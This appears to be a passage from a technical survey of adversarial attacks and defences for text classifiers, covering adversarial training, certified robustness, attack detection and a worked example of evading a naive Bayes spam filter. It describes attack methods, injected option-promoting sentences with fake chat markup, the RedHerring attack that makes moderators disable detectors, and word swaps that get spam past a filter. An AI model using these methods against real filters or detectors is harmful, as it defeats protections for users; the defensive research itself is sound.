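Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), a measure of how wrong the model is about a text x with the correct label y. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, give the adversarial version, which in slightly simplified notation is

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

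A(x) is the set of valid altered versions of x, and E is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum selects the version on which the current model has the largest error, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Adjusting the parameters can change which version is worst, so the search has to start again.

Training a text classifier on examples generated by an attack takes a lot of computation, because even an attack that tries only a small fraction of the possible edits can run the model tens of thousands of times to produce one example. Ordinary training runs the model forward and backward once per text in each epoch (a full pass through the training data).

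Some methods avoid the search by using gradients to shift the word embeddings instead of swapping words, but the shifted embeddings often match no real word. Raina and colleagues tested one such method, FreeLB, on short film reviews. It raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to only 19.5%. Most developers who want adversarial training for text therefore run an ordinary attack and treat whatever it finds as the worst case.

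### Training with TextAttack

TextAttack's augmenter uses an attack's transformation and constraints but not its goal function or search. The user chooses what fraction of each text to change and how many copies to make. The augmenter never queries the model, so it takes little compute and works with any classifier.

Morris and colleagues trained a word-level convolutional network on altered text, using training sets of different sizes drawn from the MR film reviews. One recipe randomly swapped in synonyms and inserted, deleted or reordered words, and another replaced words with near neighbours from the embeddings. Both improved accuracy most when there were very few training reviews. The test used unaltered reviews, so it did not measure robustness to attacks.

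In adversarial training, TextAttack first trains the model on the original texts for some epochs. It then runs an attack to produce an altered version of every training text, and these versions replace the originals. It repeats the attack periodically to target the model's current weaknesses.

Morris and colleagues tested this on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with 3,000 short movie reviews from SST-2. These are the accuracies with no attack and under five attacks, including the Pruthi attack, which makes typos in a limited number of words.

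| Attack | Trained on original texts only | Trained on DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | Trained on DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | Trained on TextFooler, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 76.38% | 73.16% | 61.85% |
| DeepWordBug | 23.46% | 35.07% | 44.74% | 40.09% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 4.78% | 13.42% | 29.63% |
| Pruthi | 59.01% | 57.08% | 58.28% | 52.60% |
| HotFlip | 64.57% | 65.06% | 66.87% | 55.75% |
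| BAE | 25.51% | 27.63% | 32.77% | 39.36% |

Training on reviews altered by TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 77.30% to 61.85%, where guessing would score about 50%. If all other texts were unaltered, the trained model would make fewer mistakes overall than the original only if TextFooler altered more than about 36% of the texts, and few classifiers face that many attacks.

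The TextFooler-trained model was also less accurate than the original under the Pruthi and HotFlip attacks. The attacks turned a smaller share of its correct answers into wrong ones (15% under Pruthi, compared with 24% for the original), but it had fewer correct answers to begin with. The attack success rate measures only that share, so reporting it alone would make the training look like an improvement.

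Training on text altered by DeepWordBug worked better. After 75 epochs, accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks had nearly doubled, while accuracy on unaltered reviews had fallen by only about four points. Although DeepWordBug only changes letters, the training also gave some protection against word substitution, raising accuracy by about 11 points under TextFooler and seven under BAE. Accuracy did not improve under Pruthi, which also changes letters.

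### Making the attack cheaper

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed the A2T attack ("attacking to training") specifically for use in training. Their method keeps the original texts and minimises

E[ L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, x′, y) ],

where x′ is the altered text that A2T finds and α sets how much it counts. They set α to 1, so both texts count equally.

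A2T saves time mainly in ranking the words. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and runs the model after each deletion. A2T needs only one forward and one backward pass, then scores each word by summing the absolute values of the loss gradient across its embedding. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can use 9 GB of GPU memory, with a model that needs about a tenth as much.

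Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler and 5,988 with A2T. At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 reviews in the training set once would take about four days with TextFooler and 33 hours with A2T. Yoo and Qi saved more time by making new examples only once per epoch and limiting their number to 20% of the training set's size. Using a larger share didn't make BERT more robust.

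They then attacked the trained models again, both with A2T and with attacks that they had not used in training. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary training | IMDB, A2T training | MR, ordinary training | MR, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
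| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On IMDB, training on A2T helped against all four unfamiliar attacks, including PWWS and the particle swarm, which take their substitutes from different databases. It barely helped on MR, possibly because the MR reviews are about a tenth as long or because there were fewer than half as many of them. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR, whereas the LSTM's fell.

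A fair test of this training has to attack the trained model afresh, because reusing examples that fooled the original model can overestimate the benefit. In another of their tests, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model afresh, it succeeded 66% of the time by exploiting weaknesses that training had not fixed.

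The quality of the altered texts matters too. A variant of A2T used BERT to choose the replacement words, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell on all four datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that these replacements often changed the meaning, which would mean the model was trained on wrongly labelled texts. On Yelp, the variant even raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%.

### Training on several attacks at once

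Ahmed and colleagues tested adversarial training on Bangla sentiment classifiers. Their destroR benchmark covers five models, four datasets and five attacks. They trained each model on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on examples from all their families of attack, and then measured how often each attack still succeeded:

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
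|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| One-hot word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on everything gave the lowest or joint-lowest success rate for every attack. But the differences are at most 4.5 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single random seed. The choice of model mattered much more. The BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

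Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on one attack also protects against others. Their figures can't show this, because they haven't yet published results for the same models without adversarial training, and so the 32% they report for TextFooler might be a large improvement or none at all.

Tamber and colleagues did include untrained models. They studied text scoring models, which give each text a number instead of a class, such as rerankers, which put search results in order of relevance. For edits to an existing text, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

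w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the model's score and w sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the altered text outscores the original. It therefore needs no judgement about the right score, only the assumption that typos or random word swaps shouldn't make a passage more relevant.

These are the success rates of four attacks on the reranker. In the first three, the attacker edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. In the last, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, and the attack counted as a success if the passage's score rose at all.

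| Training | Typos and simple word edits | HotFlip | Swaps from a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

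Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the model's weakness to them. It did not help against typos or HotFlip, nor did training on those help against inserted sentences. The combined training protected against both kinds of attack and slightly raised the average quality of the rankings, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a 100-point scale.

The success rates stayed high partly because the attacker had up to 512 steps. The combined training raised the average number of steps that the typo attack needed from 122 to 273, which would matter to an attacker who pays for each query. The average for swaps proposed by a language model rose only from 88 to 116.

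### Does the model only learn one attack's habits?

Training on altered text can protect a classifier against attacks other than the one used in training, but the benefit usually shrinks as the new attack becomes less like the old one. In the A2T results on IMDB, the protection carried over to three other sources of substitutes. This is evidence against the extreme view that a classifier trained against TextFooler would learn only to recognise the synonyms TextFooler uses most often and remain vulnerable to all other attacks.

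Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on short film reviews that DeepWordBug had altered. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%. Accuracy rose by three to six percentage points under three word-substitution attacks that were not used in training.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* gives a more favourable result, but from a weak test. The researchers trained BERT on spam with extra letters or invisible characters, then tested it on seven other edits. On the five visible ones, such as deleted letters, it scored within 2.3 points of a model trained on every edit. But BERT had classified at least 94% of those messages correctly before any adversarial training, so it had little room to improve. The researchers also reused altered messages they had made earlier instead of attacking the trained model again.

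Spam containing lookalike letters from other alphabets was harder to catch. Ordinary BERT caught 41.3% of it, the model trained on the two other edits caught 79.7%, and the model trained on every edit caught 99.5%. This last model also flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages, up from 0.30%, which could be a serious problem for a filter that handles millions of them.

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses one of several named options. Their attacks included sentences telling the model which option to choose. They added 761 altered texts to the training data, and gave a control model 761 unaltered copies, so that the amount of data couldn't explain the result. They also set aside whole families of attack for testing.

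Sentences with new wording, fake chat markup or false claims of expert approval succeeded about 33% of the time against the control and 3% against the trained model. Unfamiliar character tricks, such as full-width letters and soft hyphens, succeeded about 35% of the time against the control and three percentage points less often against the trained model, although its training had included typos, lookalike letters and invisible spaces. The model seems to have learned to ignore sentences that promote an option, whatever their wording, but it doesn't seem to have learned anything as general about unusual characters.

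Even the 3% is an average over fixed attack texts. In a wider set of 34 unfamiliar attack strings, the typical string fooled the trained model 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try all 34 on each text and keep the best one succeeded 58% of the time.

Training on altered text can teach a classifier to resist a broad type of edit, but developers have to know which types to expect. Adding a new type of attack to the training data usually helps more than adding more examples of a type already included. Guaranteeing robustness requires other methods.

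### Robustness that is only overconfidence

Some training methods appear to work because they hide information from the attacker. If the model assigns almost 100% confidence to every prediction, its score barely changes after an edit, so the attacker's search can't use the score to choose the next edit, even though many edits would still fool the model.

Before a classifier converts its raw scores l into probabilities, it can divide them by a number T, called the temperature:

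P(c) = e^(l_c/T) / Σᵢ e^(lᵢ/T).

Suppose the raw scores for positive and negative are 4 and 0, and an edit lowers the positive score to 2. With a temperature of T = 1, the positive probability falls from 98% to 88%, so the attacker can tell that the edit helped. With T = 0.1, the probability rounds to 100.000% both before and after the edit. The model makes the same decisions at either temperature, because temperature never changes which class has the highest score.

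Raina and colleagues made an ordinary DeBERTa model's scores extreme, and its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 17.8% to 54.4%. A recent adversarial training method accidentally had much the same effect, with an apparent accuracy of 56.5%. When the attacker rescaled the scores to a sensible range before searching, accuracy fell to 17.8% and 18.4% respectively. The smaller gains from training on DeepWordBug examples remained after rescaling, so they appear to be real. A developer who sees a sudden large gain in robustness should rescale the scores and repeat the attack before trusting the result.

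Training at a high temperature was more useful. It brings the probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn raw scores that are further apart. With T = 200 and no adversarial examples, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, even after rescaling. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. This was about as effective as training on DeepWordBug examples, and it didn't require running an attack during training.

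### When augmentation alone is worth its cost

Augmentation is a weak defence against an attacker who searches for word substitutions that fool the classifier. Yoo and Qi compared training on examples from the A2T attack with two augmentation methods that added about the same number of texts. One translated reviews into German and back, and the other, SSMBA, garbled parts of a text and had a language model restore them. On IMDB, translation cut the A2T attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 33.1% and SSMBA cut it to 29.5%, while training on the attack itself cut it to 12.7%. On MR, the two augmentation methods made almost no difference, and SSMBA made RoBERTa slightly easier to fool.

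The main reason to use augmentation is therefore to improve ordinary accuracy, and the benefit depends on the model and the amount of data. According to *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026), older classifiers such as naive Bayes usually benefit a lot, while BERT gains less, and its gains shrink as the dataset grows. This fits the result for TextAttack's convolutional network. A small model trained on 100 reviews may never have encountered the word "splendid", which BERT has already learned from a huge amount of other text.

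Even some of the reported gains for BERT may come from poor training. In a test reported in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (2024), duplicating the training examples also sometimes beat the baseline. Copies contain no new information, so the original models had probably not trained for long enough. With better training, the older augmentation methods did not help on average. Only new examples written by large language models clearly helped, in tests that started with 10 or 20 examples.

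Language models cost more to run than older augmentation methods, and *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) found that their advantage shrinks as the number of starting examples grows. They are probably worth trying for a developer with only a few dozen labelled texts. For someone training a small classifier from scratch, TextAttack's augmenter is almost free to try. With thousands of labelled texts and a pretrained model such as BERT, augmentation is unlikely to help enough to justify the effort. If people have a reason to evade the classifier, it is better to use the computing time to attack it and train it on the results.

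## Can robustness be guaranteed, or an attack detected?

An edit that nobody tried may still fool a classifier trained on altered texts. In certification, the defender fixes a table of allowed substitutes for each word, then tries to prove that no combination of them changes the classifier's answer on a given text. Detection is a less ambitious approach in which the defender leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second program to flag altered texts.

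A text has too many possible versions to certify robustness by checking each one. If a 20-word review has five choices at each position, counting the original word, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a million per second would need three years. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word, and the median IMDB review had 10³¹ versions.

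Giving all synonyms the same embedding would stop synonym swaps from having any effect, but synonyms form chains that can link words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those with their neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Bounding every version at once

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the classifier's output for every version of a text that the allowed word substitutions can produce. For each position in the text, the method records the lowest and highest value that each number in the embedding can take across the allowed words. It then uses these ranges to bound the result of every later calculation.

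In an invented example, a classifier reads a two-word review, "wonderful, quick". Each word's embedding has two numbers. The classifier multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results for both words and subtracts 0.5 to get a total, z. It labels the review positive if z is above 0.

| Word | First number | Second number | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
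| splendid | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| terrific | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| quick | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| swift | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| speedy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The original review has z = 1.7 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.2. In the first position, the first number lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. In the second position, the ranges are 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3. To find the lowest possible z, take the low end of a range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative:

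z ≥ 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) − (0.4 + 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.4.

This is above 0, so all nine versions are positive, and one calculation has proved it.

The bound is conservative because it combines the 0.5 from "splendid" with the 0.4 from "terrific", although no single word has both. The true worst case is "splendid, swift", with z = 0.7. If the classifier subtracted 1 instead of 0.5, the bound would be −0.1 and the true worst case 0.2. No attack within the table could then succeed, but the method couldn't certify this, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

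With a classifier this simple, one could just pick the worst word in each position. Real networks have several layers that combine words in more complicated ways, so the method passes the ranges from one layer to the next, and they tend to widen as they go. Jia and colleagues kept them narrow by training the network to minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets how much the bound counts. The network also learned to rearrange the embeddings so that the ranges fitted the words more tightly. Without that step, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of reviews.

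These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier provably classifies correctly in every allowed version.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The accuracy against the best possible attack lies somewhere between the two columns, which differ by less than a percentage point for the network trained with interval bounds. For the network trained on altered copies, a better attack might lower the 35.2% accuracy a great deal or hardly at all.

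In the same year, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied interval bounds to changed characters as well as synonyms in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. But the method works only for fairly shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the bounds became too wide to certify anything.

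### Voting over random versions

Randomised smoothing does not require looking inside the network. The defender makes many random versions of the incoming text, classifies each one, and gives the answer with the most votes. An attacker who swaps a few words changes only some of the random versions, and the defender can calculate how many votes the swaps could change.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, gave each word a list of up to 100 related words and replaced every word in the text with a random choice from its list. Suppose an attacker swaps "quick" for "swift". If each list has 100 words and the two share 95 of them, a random draw from the new list behaves exactly like a draw from the old one 95% of the time. Call this overlap q. If the attacker swaps R words, the draws match at every position with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R, so no class can gain or lose more than

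Q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_R

of the votes. In the worst case, the correct class loses Q and the runner-up gains Q. The result is therefore certain to hold if the correct class leads by more than 2Q.

Suppose the correct class has 80% of the votes and the only other class has 20%, a lead of 0.60. Two swaps, each with an overlap of 0.95, give Q = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. 2Q is then 0.195, which is less than the lead, so the answer is safe. It stays safe for up to six such swaps. With seven, Q is just over 0.30, so 2Q exceeds the lead and the proof fails.

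That would be of little use in the case Ye and colleagues tested, a 200-word review in which the attacker may change every word. Their lists help because they are built by following chains of synonyms. All the words in a chain of 100 or fewer get the same list, so q is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't change the votes. Swaps can change the votes only in longer chains.

The defender estimates the votes from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 99%. The method works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. An ordinary BERT model had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

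The size of the lists matters a lot. With a convolutional network on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.47% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.58% certified accuracy. With 100 words, the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%. With 1,000 they were 67.54% and 65.13%, because the random versions retained too little information about the original. *Text-CRS* (2023) refines the method by drawing close synonyms more often than distant ones.

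RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needs no synonym table. It hides a random selection of words, often most of them, and takes a vote over many such versions. If the hidden words include all the ones the attacker changed, the masked text is the same as it would have been without the attack. For a text of L words with k left visible and d changed by the attacker, the chance of this is

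C(L − d, k) / C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a 40-word news item with four words left visible, a single changed word stays hidden 90% of the time, so it can move at most 10% of the votes. Five changed words all stay hidden 57% of the time and can move up to 43%, so this simple bound certifies the answer only if it has more than 93% of the votes. RanMASK's own bound is somewhat tighter. Zeng and colleagues certified over half of AG's News texts against any change to five words, and over half of the SST-2 film reviews against any change to two. The changed words can be synonyms, typos or anything else.

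*MaskPure* (2024) gives RanMASK's results on AG's News at several masking rates:

| Words hidden | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Changed words that over half the texts withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

Random masking can look more robust than it is when tested with ordinary attacks. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model was hardest to fool when it classified one masked version of each text, and became easier to fool as it averaged over more versions. The randomness in its answers had disrupted the attacker's search, much as extreme confidence scores do. Certificates don't have this problem because they don't depend on a search.

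More recent work has extended smoothing to other systems. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect models that rank search results.

### A 2026 method and its 90.7%

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, try to limit how fast a classifier's score can change. For a single input number that moves by δ, their guarantee is

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ M|δ| + ½T|δ|²,

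where M is the steepest slope the score F can have anywhere and T is the fastest rate at which that slope can change. Training adds a penalty for large values of either, which should give a smoother decision boundary. An earlier method, GBM, penalised only M.

The formula is correct, but the new term doesn't strengthen the guarantee. M limits the slope everywhere, so M|δ| is already a valid bound, and adding a positive amount only loosens it. Any benefit from T must come from its effect on training.

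Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo questions into ten topics. The figure is the share of 1,000 correctly classified questions that the network still got right after the particle swarm attack. It isn't a certified accuracy in the sense used by Jia and colleagues, because a better attack might succeed more than 9.3% of the time.

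The network was also less accurate on unaltered questions, classifying 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. Multiplying 63.3% by 90.7% gives about 57% of all questions still classified correctly under attack. The same calculation for GBM gives 49%, so the improvement is about eight points rather than the 23.4 the paper reports.

S-GBT did better with a recurrent network on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%, and the network kept between 85.6% and 92.4% of its correct answers under three attacks. But the method doesn't suit the many convolutional networks that use a function made of straight lines. The slope of such a function almost never changes, so T has nothing to penalise.

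### Edits outside the table

A certificate for a synonym table covers only the words in the table. If the table lists "splendid" and "terrific" for "wonderful", an attacker can still use "marvellous", misspell the word or add a sentence at the end. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier methods rely on the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows how the attacker will choose synonyms. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym list, but did not test this.

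The table can also contain mistakes. If it listed "just" as a substitute for "hardly", a certified classifier would have to give "hardly memorable" and "just memorable" the same label, so it would be wrong about one of them even though the proof was valid.

RanMASK's certificates cover any replacement words, but only up to a limited number of changes, and an attacker can change more. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on AG's News against MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as swapping words, and MAYA succeeded 78% of the time. The certificates never covered edits that large, so the result doesn't contradict them, but it does show how limited their coverage is.

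### Cleaning the text before classifying it

A simpler defence against typos is to correct the text before classifying it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) lists several versions, from ordinary spell-checkers to programs that use the surrounding words to choose a correction.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recognition model in front of the classifier. They trained it to recover words misspelled through added, missing or swapped letters or keyboard slips. A single well-chosen character edit had cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser restored it to 75%. This was better than ordinary spell-checkers or adversarial training achieved.

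A more accurate recogniser didn't always make the classifier more robust. Robustness also depends on how many different outputs an attacker can get by misspelling one word. If ten misspellings of "wonderful" all produce the same wrong output, the attacker has only one option to try. A recogniser that is usually right but makes several different errors gives the attacker more options.

Synonym swaps need a different kind of cleaning. Synonym encoding, or SEM, gives words with similar meanings the same code. In Bouri and colleagues' tests on IMDB, SEM lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 87.6%. Under the PWWS attack, the network kept 62.2% of its correct answers with SEM and 0.6% without it.

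### Detecting replaced words

RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, uses ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to spot replaced words, to detect word substitution attacks. During that training, a second model filled random gaps in a text with plausible words, and ELECTRA had to identify which words were original. Word substitution attacks leave similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without further training.

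The detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It submits both the received text and the masked text to the classifier, and squares the change in confidence in the class predicted for the received text.
4. It flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means a change in confidence of more than 0.3.

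In one example, an attack made the classifier label a sports story as science and technology with 63% confidence. After masking, the classifier was 98% confident that the story was about sports. Its confidence in the wrong label therefore fell from 0.63 to at most 0.02, a drop of at least 0.61, which gives a score of at least 0.37.

GradMask, a rival detector, masks the words that matter most to the classifier. This also damages ordinary texts, because the most important words in an unaltered review are the ones that express its opinion. The words ELECTRA flags as unusual in an ordinary text are more often names and rare terms, and masking them rarely changes the classification.

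Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on texts that four TextAttack recipes had altered to fool BERT. These are the shares it caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of unaltered texts:

| Attack | AG's News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TFAdjusted | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

FGWS, a detector that Mozes and colleagues built on their finding about rare words, caught between 62% and 91% of the same texts. It replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. It therefore does poorly against BAE, which often picks common words.

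A false alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. Suppose 100 texts out of 100,000 are attacks. The detector catches about 98 of them and also flags 9,990 normal texts, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

The attacks in this test were also not designed to evade the detector. ELECTRA is free to download, so an attacker could add it as another constraint and reject any replacement it flags. That would leave fewer words to choose from, but TextAttack's recipes already filter candidates in much the same way.

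### Setting off false alarms on purpose

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that fools the detector instead of the classifier. The attacker edits a text so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still gives the right label. A human moderator who checks the alarm sees a correctly classified text and concludes that the detector is faulty.

The attacker ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, then uses BERT to suggest words to insert beside the most important one. The attacker keeps a suggestion if it triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that brings the detector closest to reporting an attack and moves on to the next most important word. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made the detector report an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier gave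 the correct label with 93% confidence.

Rusert tested FGWS and two other detectors, WDR and UAPAD, on four datasets. WDR deletes words one at a time and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's scores. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text and checks whether the label changes. Under attack, the share of texts correctly left unflagged fell by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for each of the others. The largest fall for FGWS, from 87.4% to 7.7%, was on short film reviews. The classifiers' accuracy rose by three to eight points because the attacker rejected any word that caused a mistake.

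The classifier hadn't made a mistake, so the moderator had nothing to correct, although the detectors were arguably right because somebody had tampered with the texts. Three people judged 120 texts while seeing both the classifier's and the detector's verdicts. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 41% of those altered by RedHerring.

Rusert describes how a spammer could use this. The spammer keeps sending harmless messages that set off the detector, moderators approve them one after another, and the company eventually switches the detector off. The spammer then sends the real spam. This is plausible, especially if most alarms are already false, but the experiment measured agreement on single texts, not whether moderators lose trust over weeks. The attacker also needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, which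 few companies would provide.

Training WDR on RedHerring's texts raised its accuracy on new ones by only five to ten points, and it stayed below 17%. Ignoring the alarm whenever the classifier is more than 90% confident worked better. With FGWS on AG's News, this rule raised the average share of RedHerring texts handled correctly from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered the share of PWWS attacks caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. The rule would also let through attacks that make the classifier confident in the wrong label, as when swapping "perfect" for "spotless" left BERT 100% confident in its error.

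Rusert didn't test RTD-Guard, which might resist better because it looks for odd words as well as a change in confidence. But WDR also relies on changes in the classifier's scores, and it failed badly.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network on IMDB | 89% to 81% | Training takes 2 to 4 times as long |
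| SAFER, BERT on IMDB | 91% to at least 87.35% | Many classifications per text |
| RanMASK, AG's News | 96.2% with 40% of words hidden, 91.1% with 90% | Many classifications per text |
| S-GBT, convolutional network on Yahoo questions | 72.6% to 63.3% | Extra penalties during training |
| Synonym encoding, convolutional network on IMDB | 89.7% to 87.6% | A lookup for each word |
| RTD-Guard | Unchanged, but false alarms on 10% of texts | About 4 times the running time |

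SAFER's certified accuracy is a minimum for its accuracy on unaltered texts, because a classifier can't be certified on a text it gets wrong. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a much larger loss of accuracy in its tests, where SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

The methods also differ in when they need extra computation. Interval bounds slow down training, but afterwards Jia and colleagues could certify 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours to test them. Smoothing needs no special network, but a vote over 1,000 random versions multiplies the computation for every classification by 1,000. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news texts and WDR took 384.1, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone to process them. Smoothing probably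 takes too much computation to run on every message in a service that handles millions of short messages a day, though it could serve as a second check on the few where a mistake would do serious harm.

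## How do word changes get spam past a filter?

Many early spam filters scored an email by adding up evidence from its words. The usual method was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in ham (legitimate mail). It is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, so word order makes no difference. Spammers could lower an email's spam score by adding words common in ham or replacing words common in spam.

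### The sum behind a naive Bayes filter

For a message with the words w₁ to wₙ, the filter calculates

log [P(spam | message) / P(ham | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | ham)].

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. On the right, the first term depends on how common spam is overall. Each word raises the total if it is more common in spam than in ham, and lowers it if it is less common.

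In this invented example, the message is "Claim your free prize today". The filter has seen equal amounts of spam and ham, so the first term is 0.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 8% | 2% | 4 | 1.386 |
| your | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.792 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 2.996 |
| today | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | −0.223 |

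The total is 6.356, which means odds of 576 to 1, or a 99.8% probability of spam. Suppose the filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 90%, which corresponds to a total above 2.197.

The spammer could add three words at the end. If "meeting" is ten times as common in ham as in spam, it lowers the total by 2.303. If "attached" and "thanks" are each five times as common in ham, they lower it by 1.609 each. The total falls to 0.835, a 70% probability of spam, and the message gets through.

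Replacing three words works about as well. Suppose "collect" and "complimentary" are equally common in spam and ham, and "gift" is only twice as common in spam. The offer in "Collect your complimentary gift today" is the same, but the total is then 0.875, or a 71% probability of spam.

A spammer can add any number of words to a message, but can replace only those words that the filter associates with spam and that have a suitable synonym. However, a message with replaced words has no block of irrelevant text to reveal it as spam.

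### Finding the cheapest disguise

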